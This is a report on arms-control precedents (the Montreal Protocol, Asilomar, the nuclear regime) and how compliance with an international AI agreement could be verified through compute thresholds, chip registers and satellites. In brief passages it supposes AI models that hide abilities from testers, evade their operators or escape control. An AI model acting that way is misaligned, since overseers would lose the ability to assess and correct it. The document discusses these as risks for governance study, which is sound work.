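China and India did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and both countries soon joined the protocol. Donors have since paid in roughly $5 billion. Developing countries also got about ten more years to comply.

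If members of the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds all members after about six months, without ratification. By 1992, members had replaced the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country ratifies.

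The Montreal Protocol has had better results than any weapons treaty. Its 198 parties have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. In 2022 an international scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

The protocol achieved this with rather light verification. Governments report their own figures, and no inspectorate checks the factories. A committee deals with countries that miss their targets, usually by arranging help. Members can also suspend a country's trading privileges. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline, donors paid to close its CFC plants.

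Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check on what countries report, but tracing a violation to its source can take years. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, another team used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

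### What the substitutes contributed

Substitutes made the protocol possible and partly explain its success, but the treaty also gave companies a reason to develop them. Makers of spray cans could switch at once, but in 1987 there were no good replacements on the market for many refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when American regulation seemed unlikely. It started again in 1986, as a treaty became more likely and it could expect to sell the replacements.

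Methyl bromide, a pesticide that the protocol also covers, was harder to phase out because its replacements were worse. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but strawberry and tomato growers argued that nothing else worked as well, and the members granted exemptions. The American exemption for 2005 exceeded a third of the country's original consumption.

The United States also had unusually good reasons to act. Its government estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it over $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the country even if no other country had joined.

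### Scientists who stopped first

In 1974 eleven biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a common gut bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance. Laboratories seem to have kept to the pause.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They concluded that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical barriers included sealed cabinets and special air systems, and biological barriers were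 bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976. Universities that took NIH money had to follow them and set up biosafety committees, or risk losing the funds. Private companies could comply voluntarily. Britain created an advisory group the same year and legally required notification of experiments from 1978. The NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

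Asilomar worked under favourable conditions. The field was small and mostly publicly funded, and the industry hardly existed yet. The participants also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat, partly to exploit genetic engineering, and an agreement among scientists could not stop that weapons programme.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. The scientists wrote that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread widely and kill people,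 animals and plants. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody build one without compelling evidence of safety. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

Since then, the debate has mostly been about how far research should go. Some researchers doubt that a mirror bacterium would thrive in the wild. Others fear that restrictions would hinder research on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also remove a large obstacle to building a mirror cell. The BWC already forbids mirror bacteria as weapons, but no treaty specifically forbids creating them for research. Restraint has been fairly easy so far because nobody earns money from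 mirror bacteria and chemists can make mirror molecules without them.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Rule | Thing controlled | Verification | Consequence of a breach | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most parties may not acquire nuclear weapons | Plutonium, uranium and their plants | Accounts and inspections | Report to the Security Council | Nearly every state |
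| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | Germs and toxins, by purpose | None | Complaint to the Security Council | 189 states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons; destroy stockpiles | Toxic chemicals, by purpose, with lists | Declarations and inspections | Loss of rights; referral to the UN | 193 states |
| Montreal Protocol | Phase out by set dates | Listed chemicals, by weighted tonnes | Countries' own figures; air measurements | Help, then possible loss of trading privileges | 198 parties |
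| NIH guidelines after Asilomar | Match precautions to risk | Recombinant DNA experiments | Local biosafety committees | Loss of research funds | Institutions with NIH money |

Stricter verification has not always meant greater success, since the Montreal Protocol has done better than the CWC with much lighter checks. Success is most closely associated with how little the parties lost by complying, which is not one of the five elements. Companies could sell other refrigerants, biologists could go on with most of their experiments, and the American and Russian armies no longer wanted their ageing chemical weapons. The worst breaches came from governments that still valued what they had promised to give up. It also seems to help if someone other than the Security Council can penalize violations, as trading partners and research funders can.

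Five cases can't establish this. They differ in age, membership, subject and number of producers, as well as in the design of their rules, so several explanations fit equally well. They are also all well known, and including forgotten agreements might change the comparison. The measure of success varies too, since scientists can measure ozone but can't count secret weapons laboratories. A year without a proven breach of the BWC may only mean that nobody was in a position to find one.

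Individual cases can still disprove sweeping claims. The Montreal Protocol succeeded without an international inspectorate, so not every regime needs one. But the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a treaty without an inspectorate can fail badly even if most countries have joined it.

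## Whether AI is like nuclear technology

The biological, chemical and ozone treaties all hold lessons for AI, but people most often mention the nuclear regime as a model. The argument for copying it has five premises.

1. AI, like nuclear weapons, could cause catastrophic harm that crosses borders.
2. The dangerous activity needs a scarce and visible input, which is enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a frontier model.
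3. Outsiders can tell dangerous uses from ordinary ones.
4. Only a few actors can do it, and states control them.
5. Rival states fear the same outcome.

Therefore, controls like the nuclear ones could work for AI.

The argument doesn't require AI to resemble a bomb in other ways. Its premises aren't entirely true of nuclear technology either, since the same enrichment plant can serve a reactor or a bomb. Its conclusion is also limited to what the nuclear regime has achieved, which is well short of complete success.

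### Who makes the comparison

Analysts have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. People have used it to argue both for racing to build advanced AI and for regulating it, so the comparison alone can't settle which to do. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to win the race for advanced AI. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025, and President Trump has used nearly the same phrase, according to Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres instead proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of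 the Atomic Scientists (2024), and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the agency that regulates American nuclear power plants.

Researchers are divided too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. The business scholar Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Foreign Policy* that AI should be grouped with nuclear weapons rather than electrification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also relies on nuclear precedents, partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence, which makes the comparison convenient but isn't evidence that it is right.

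The most direct criticism of the comparison is *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz in AI Frontiers. They argue that AI has too many uses and no input as controllable as uranium, and that its strategic value grows by degrees, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that many use nuclear history for purposes other than a blueprint, such as borrowing concepts like deterrence or identifying mistakes to avoid. One of the reviewed studies concludes from the failed Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Most criticism of the analogy doesn't undermine these uses, but they don't show that nuclear-style controls would work for AI.

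### The evidence for catastrophe

In 1940, five years before the first nuclear explosion, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Their figure was far too low, but others could correct their equation. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 then showed that the bomb worked, so people no longer needed the equation to know this.

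Nobody has an equation that connects the size of an AI model to the number of people it could kill. The case that AI could cause a catastrophe rests on incidents such as those of summer 2026, laboratory tests, theoretical arguments and the judgement of experts, who disagree. In 2025, Kahn and Horowitz doubted that anyone had established even the narrower claim that models could help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warned that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

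Supporters of the analogy can reply that physics established what one bomb does to a city, but not whether a nuclear war could end civilisation. That depends largely on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Scientists first modelled this in detail in 1983, fifteen years after the NPT opened for signature, and they still dispute how severe it would be. Governments therefore built the nuclear regime without proof of an existential risk. A danger that they took seriously was enough, and AI agents that break into other countries' systems may already be one.

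This reply works for undemanding measures like incident reporting. A limit on frontier training would be a much greater burden, and a government that thinks loss of control is far-fetched will not accept it. Scientists also cannot settle the question by demonstration, as they did in 1945, because a full demonstration of irreversible loss of control would itself be the disaster.

### Uranium and chips

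Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, as are the plants that make them. Chips are similar, because sand is cheap but very few companies can turn it into an advanced processor. Kahn and Horowitz name three firms that the supply depends on: Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs.

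Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because their supply chain is more concentrated. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The data centres that train frontier models are also huge and use as much electricity as a city.

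Critics of the nuclear comparison have good counterarguments. Kahn and Horowitz point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and they expect Chinese firms to learn to make their own. Chips also give off no radiation that an inspector could detect.

A deeper difference is that physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls as researchers find better methods. A limit on chips that keeps a dangerous model out of reach today may not in five years. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if more computing power stopped producing better models, if methods improved greatly, or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

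AI chips are more like the centrifuges in an enrichment plant than like uranium, the usual comparison. Uranium becomes part of the bomb, whereas chips are equipment that their owner can use again after making a model. The closest thing to enriched uranium is the model's weights, and anyone who has them can copy them. Chip controls can therefore slow the development of dangerous models, but they do much less about models that already exist.

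### When dual-use technology defeats arms control

The premise that outsiders can recognise dangerous uses has been studied most systematically. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe asked why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others when almost all technology has both military and civilian uses. They rated 24 technologies, from firearms to satellites, on two scales.

The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on whether the two look alike, whether they are developed and deployed in the same way, and how quickly one can become the other. When the uses are hard to distinguish, states need closer inspections to catch cheating.

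The second scale is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. The more widely it is used, the more an inspection can reveal beyond the technology itself. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one in a drone factory might learn about many other weapons and commercial products.

Together the scales give four combinations.

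| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Intrusive inspections can work: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Intelligence and restricted inspections can work: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones |

In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe found five technologies in this zone in recent decades. Only one of them, biotechnology, had an agreement, and that treaty has no verification.

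A technology can move between zones. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, and talks on a missile freeze failed because the Soviets refused the inspections that the United States wanted. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

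Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspectors, because American officials thought they could recognise such a weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted to count the Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, the Americans refused, and three rounds of talks failed.

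The theory fits these cases well, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. They also treat power and politics as causes, alongside technology.

### Placing AI on the two scales

AI scores badly on the first scale because its harmless and harmful uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds weaknesses in a company's software so that engineers can repair them can find the same weaknesses for an attacker. Both uses can run on the same chips in the same building, and switching between them may take only a new instruction. On the second scale, AI already has uses in most industries and many military tasks, and copying a model costs almost nothing. Together, these scores put AI in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe also place it there, and they expect "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it.

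That conclusion is too strong for some kinds of agreement. Vaynman and Volpe's own rules might exclude AI from their data set. They left out technologies that only make other things work better, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They note that states have never limited the excluded technologies, but one reason they give is that states had little to gain from doing so, which may not be true of AI.

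The distinction between military and civilian use also doesn't help with loss of control, which could start with a model built for either purpose. A rule could cover every training run above a certain size, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. The consultants of 1946 proposed treating national uranium mines the same way, regardless of their purpose.

AI as a whole therefore falls in the dead zone, but frontier training is near its edge, because very large training runs happen at a small number of sites and outsiders can see the buildings and their power supply. Secrecy is the harder problem, since the same data centre may serve banks and armies, and the details of a training run are among a company's most valuable secrets. This makes frontier training more like warships than uranium, and states have usually limited warships by watching from outside or by restricting what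 inspectors could see.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks such problems could reinforce each other. An adversary might learn more from closer monitoring, but limits on monitoring leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more of it. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They agreed instead on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. An AI agreement could likewise cover giant data centres and leave out smaller ones.

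Vaynman and Volpe suggest controlling how states use technologies like AI instead of whether they have them. They acknowledge that other states could then react only after the damage was done. Reacting afterward may be tolerable for a cyberattack but would be too late for an irreversible loss of control.

### Private companies and open models

Companies are building frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Releasing a model doesn't kill anyone directly, but others may later use it to cause large-scale harm.

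Companies also run nuclear power plants and chemical factories, and governments require them to admit inspectors, so private ownership of AI is a weaker objection than it first seems. The premise that states control the actors is true in the sense that the US and Chinese governments could control their own AI companies, as the US government did with its access order in June 2026. Both have mostly chosen not to, because they want their companies to win.

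Open-weight models are a bigger difficulty. LaRoche and Panda, quoted by Gibbons, argued in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a powerful and adaptable tool. Nuclear exporters have sold reactors too freely, as Canada did to India, but they could tighten their rules for later sales, and the reactors already sold did not multiply. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and anyone with suitable computers can run the model or retrain it.

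Large parts of the industry want more open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter supporting them, and more than 270 had signed it by early August, according to Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Four days after the letter, employees of frontier AI companies published a warning, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures. Open models let small firms, researchers and poorer countries use AI without depending on a few American companies. A government could preserve almost all of these benefits by banning the release of only the most dangerous models, but it would have to decide before a model was released, and other governments would have to do the same.

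### What restraint would cost

Kahn and Horowitz point out that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country that joined the NPT could still build reactors, so it gave up nuclear weapons without losing much economic value. The most useful AI models, however, may also be the most dangerous, because the skills that make an agent good at running a business or a laboratory also help it evade control.

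A limit on frontier models would leave existing ones in use, and people have barely begun to explore what those can do. Narrower models might also replace general ones for some purposes, as substitutes replaced CFCs. But the leading companies, and the governments behind them, would give up future profits and power that they value highly. The older regimes did worst when governments still wanted what they had promised to give up. This is probably the most serious weakness in the analogy, and better inspections would not fix it.

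### Whether rivals fear the same outcome

A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, included in Hatz's review, argues that the NPT became possible only after American and Soviet leaders knew that each could destroy the other's country. Daley doubts that an AI race offers a similar basis for restraint. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have little reason to accept limits or even to tell its rival what it was training.

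Limits on AI are harder to agree on because its value grows by degrees. A country with enough nuclear warheads to survive an attack and strike back gains little from another hundred, so it loses little by agreeing to a ceiling. But each improvement in AI may bring a further advantage, so no level is an obvious place to stop.

The risk of losing control of AI, however, gives rivals a reason for restraint that they did not have in the nuclear race. Countries do not expect their own missiles to hit them, but an AI model that escapes control could harm the country that built it. On this view, winning the race gives no protection, and even the leading country should want limits. The argument can persuade only governments that believe the risk is real, and the American and Chinese governments describe it very differently in public. Even where they disagree about it, they might both want to keep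 powerful models from terrorists, much as the superpowers both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries.

Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a substitute for shared fear, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hatz also describes. Each power would hold back because its rival could sabotage its AI projects. The threat would depend on good intelligence about where those projects were, so the power that hid its projects best would have an advantage. Governments might also conclude from the bombing of Iran's inspected plants that it is better to hide such projects.

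### A stolen copy

Suppose a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, which is enough for one bomb at most. The owner now has 8 kg less, so stocktaking may reveal the loss. The thief has to carry radioactive metal past detectors and then use explosives and precision tools to make it into a weapon. If the police recover the plutonium, the danger is over.

Suppose a thief steals a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. The company still has its own copy, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and only its computer logs might reveal the theft. The thief can make a hundred more copies overnight, so police who seize one can't know whether others remain.

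Nuclear secrets have leaked as well. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Soviet spies copied plans of the American bomb. The nuclear regime survived such leaks because a design is useless without uranium or plutonium. Model weights are a finished product, not just a design, but a thief still needs chips to run them. Running a frontier model requires expensive servers, and running thousands of copies at once requires a data centre. Cloud companies could therefore make a stolen model harder to use on a large scale by checking their customers, although a few copies might be enough for some attacks.

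The best protection is to prevent weights from being stolen. Belfield reported in 2024 that none of the companies met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The two highest levels are meant to keep out states' spies. International rules could require better security. But while the IAEA tries to find out what plutonium is missing and where it went, no regime could do this for stolen weights.

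### A model improved step by step

The second hard case looks more favourable to the analogy. A country can enrich uranium for a power station, then keep enriching it in the same plant until it can be used in a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Enrichment removes these other atoms, most of them early in the process.

| Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Other atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work done |
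|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.7% | 140 | None |
| Typical reactor fuel | 4% | 24 | 66% |
| Officially "highly enriched" | 20% | 4 | 90% |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 60% | 0.7 | 98% |
| Weapons grade | 90% | 0.1 | 100% |

A country that has made reactor fuel has already done two-thirds of the enrichment work for a weapon, which is why inspectors watch civilian plants so closely and a large stock of reactor fuel can worry a country's neighbours. (This share comes from the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming that the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.)

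A developer can improve a civilian AI model in stages, much as uranium is enriched. It first trains a general model, then adds further training, better tools and more time to reason. Each step has an ordinary purpose, such as fixing software faster, but at some point the model may become able to break into a power grid or evade its operators. As with uranium, the last steps can be short compared with the earlier ones, because specialising a capable model takes far less computing power than building one.

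The comparison with nuclear technology fails for inspections. Inspectors can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is from a sample, but a model has many abilities, and testers can miss one because they asked in the wrong way or because the model hid it. Governments also know what counts as weapons-grade uranium, but nobody knows at what point a model becomes too dangerous. That point may depend on the tools the model has and on how well other people defend themselves. As Belfield notes, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it or even after releasing it, whereas enriching uranium to 90% is always deliberate.

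AI and nuclear technology also differ in civilian demand. Ordinary power stations have no use for uranium enriched to 60%, so Iran's stockpile was suspicious in itself. Customers want better AI models however capable the current ones are, so a company does not arouse suspicion just by continuing to improve its model.

AI models need repeated checks because a single test before release would miss abilities that appear during training or that later improvements add. Developers would need to test at fixed points along the way and stop some distance below the level of ability that worries them, as the IAEA starts monitoring uranium long before it is enriched to 90%. But if someone else improves an open-weight model, perhaps no one will run those tests.

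### Aviation, biology and electricity

Kahn and Horowitz would rather start from bodies that manage widely available technology, such as ICAO, the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Telecommunication Union. Aviation is a good model for certifying products, reporting incidents and having an international body check national regulators. It suits accidents with ordinary AI products, where people can learn from one failure before the next. It is less useful for failures that people can't recover from, or for a race to deploy AI before it is safe, since airlines don't race to fly before their aircraft are safe.

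Pathogens are the closest comparison to an AI model's weights. They can reproduce, are small enough to carry in a pocket, and can be used to make vaccines or weapons. These properties make them hard to control, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them. Biology is therefore a discouraging precedent for international control. It is a better precedent for laboratory practice, since AI companies could estimate the danger of a training run beforehand and choose precautions to match, as biologists agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference to do for genetic engineering experiments.

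AI resembles electricity in how it spreads through the economy. Governments regulate electricity through rules for appliances and the grid rather than a non-proliferation treaty, and most AI rules could reasonably take that form. But electricity doesn't pursue goals or hide from inspectors. Someone who chooses this analogy has already assumed that loss of control is not a serious risk, while someone who compares AI to the bomb has assumed the opposite.

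Nuclear power stations are a useful alternative to nuclear weapons as a comparison for AI. In October 2026, a former safety lead at OpenAI called for AI releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Some of the studies in Hatz's review recommend another rule from the nuclear power industry, which requires a developer to show that its risks are below a set level before going ahead. A government could introduce both requirements without a treaty, but companies elsewhere would not have to follow them.

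### What survives of the analogy

Each premise of the comparison is partly true of AI, but less so than of nuclear weapons. The comparison is strongest for training frontier models, which still requires scarce chips and large, visible buildings, and weakest for finished models, because nobody can count or recall the copies. A nuclear-style regime for AI would therefore have to apply most of its controls before and during training, and protect the weights from the moment they exist.

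Nuclear experience also helps clarify what to verify. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that people in AI often confuse IAEA safeguards with the verification of arms control treaties between rivals. Applied to AI, safeguards might mean auditing how a company uses its data centres, while arms control might mean convincing China that American companies had kept within an agreed limit. Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work for both now, even though politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will probably be the main one for AI.

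LaRoche and Panda (2026) write in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than seeking international frameworks. The two tasks are connected, because a government that can't find out what its own companies are training can't give a rival reliable information about it. But with national rules alone, every government would worry that restraint at home helps its competitors, so there is still a case for an international agreement, even if the nuclear regime is an imperfect model for it.

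## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

An international agreement would ease governments' fear of falling behind only if each could find out whether the others were keeping to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that it helps to know where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, adds to this list whether developers have run safety tests properly. Chips are the easiest of these to check because they are physical objects.

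The methods also differ in how much cooperation they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware.

### How large a training run is

Rules on frontier AI often measure a model by its training compute, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in training, roughly 40% of its maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The run therefore takes

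*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds*

A developer who wants to finish in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) needs about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1 kW each, the chips draw 29 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a data centre's total power, including cooling and other equipment, at around 1.3 times the power of its computers. The whole site would therefore draw about 38 MW, as much as 38,000 American homes.

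The calculation is different for newer chips. The first cluster at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 110,000 GB200 chips. Their servers draw 210 MW, or 1.9 kW per chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) rates the cluster as equal to 278,000 H100s. Each GB200 is therefore equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and should deliver around 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second.

Training runs have grown too. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run, which trained Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The newest models have probably used more. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026.

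| Training run | Chip | Chips for 100 days | Power of servers | Power of whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | H100 | 29,000 | 29 MW | 38 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | GB200 | 11,600 | 22 MW | 29 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | GB200 | 58,000 | 110 MW | 140 MW |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (guess for 2026) | GB200 | 150,000 | 290 MW | 370 MW |

Satellites can detect sites of all these sizes. The largest training runs need ever bigger sites, but a run of any fixed size needs fewer chips and less power each year. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A single run using all its chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days.

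### Compute thresholds and why they age

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in its frontier AI law later that year.

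A compute threshold is appealing because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, so a rule can apply before the model exists. However, compute is a crude measure of danger, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, so a rule written for a few exceptional models can end up covering a whole industry. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would pass a threshold set at ten times today's largest run in about 17 months. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

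It also misses models that it should catch, for three reasons.

- **Training becomes more efficient.** OpenAI's GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*. The estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably spent more on GPT-5 once experiments are included.
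- **Models use compute when they run.** A model that can work on a problem for an hour often does better than one that has to answer in seconds. A threshold for training ignores this compute.
- **Training can spread over several sites.** There are limits to how long a run can usefully last, and Epoch AI expects that developers may respond by dividing training among more clusters. A rule then has to count the whole run, although an inspector at any one site sees only part of it.

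Governments can lower a threshold as methods improve, but this makes checking harder. A 100-day training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 2,900 H100s and 3 MW of power. The EU can accept this because it relies mainly on companies to report their own models and can fine those that don't. Rivals who distrust each other would need a way to find such a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that published treaty proposals would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest limit would be by far the hardest to police.

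### Chip registers

A register of AI chips would work like a register of cars. Manufacturers would report each chip's serial number, and owners would report where they keep it and when they sell it. New chips are easy to count because few companies make them or their parts. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they use.

Chips already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A register has to record users as well as owners, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives only a wide range for Google DeepMind's use at the end of 2025, from 1.0 to 2.5 million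 H100-equivalents.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 km away. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress against smuggling to China, would allow this method, facility inspections or statements from companies as checks on location. In March 2026 the American chip industry's association called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the demands, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

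At the end of November, Nvidia itself began to require something similar of cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. They must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). The US Commerce Department can audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

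Chip registers are among the methods closest to everyday use, though so far they are used for American export controls. China would be very unlikely to accept an international register run by Nvidia and the US government. It would presumably want the register to cover American data centres too, and the United States would want it to include Huawei's chips.

### Satellites and power meters

Governments can monitor large data centres by satellite without permission. Analysts look for chillers and cooling towers and use them to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. In September 2025, a satellite image of the Colossus 2 data centre showed 121 new chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of computing equipment. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX reported 210 MW for the first cluster.

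Estimating computing capacity from power takes more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Chinese site with 170 MW of computers has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed that its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would have estimated about 200,000. Satellite images can't show which chips are in a building, so they work best with a register.

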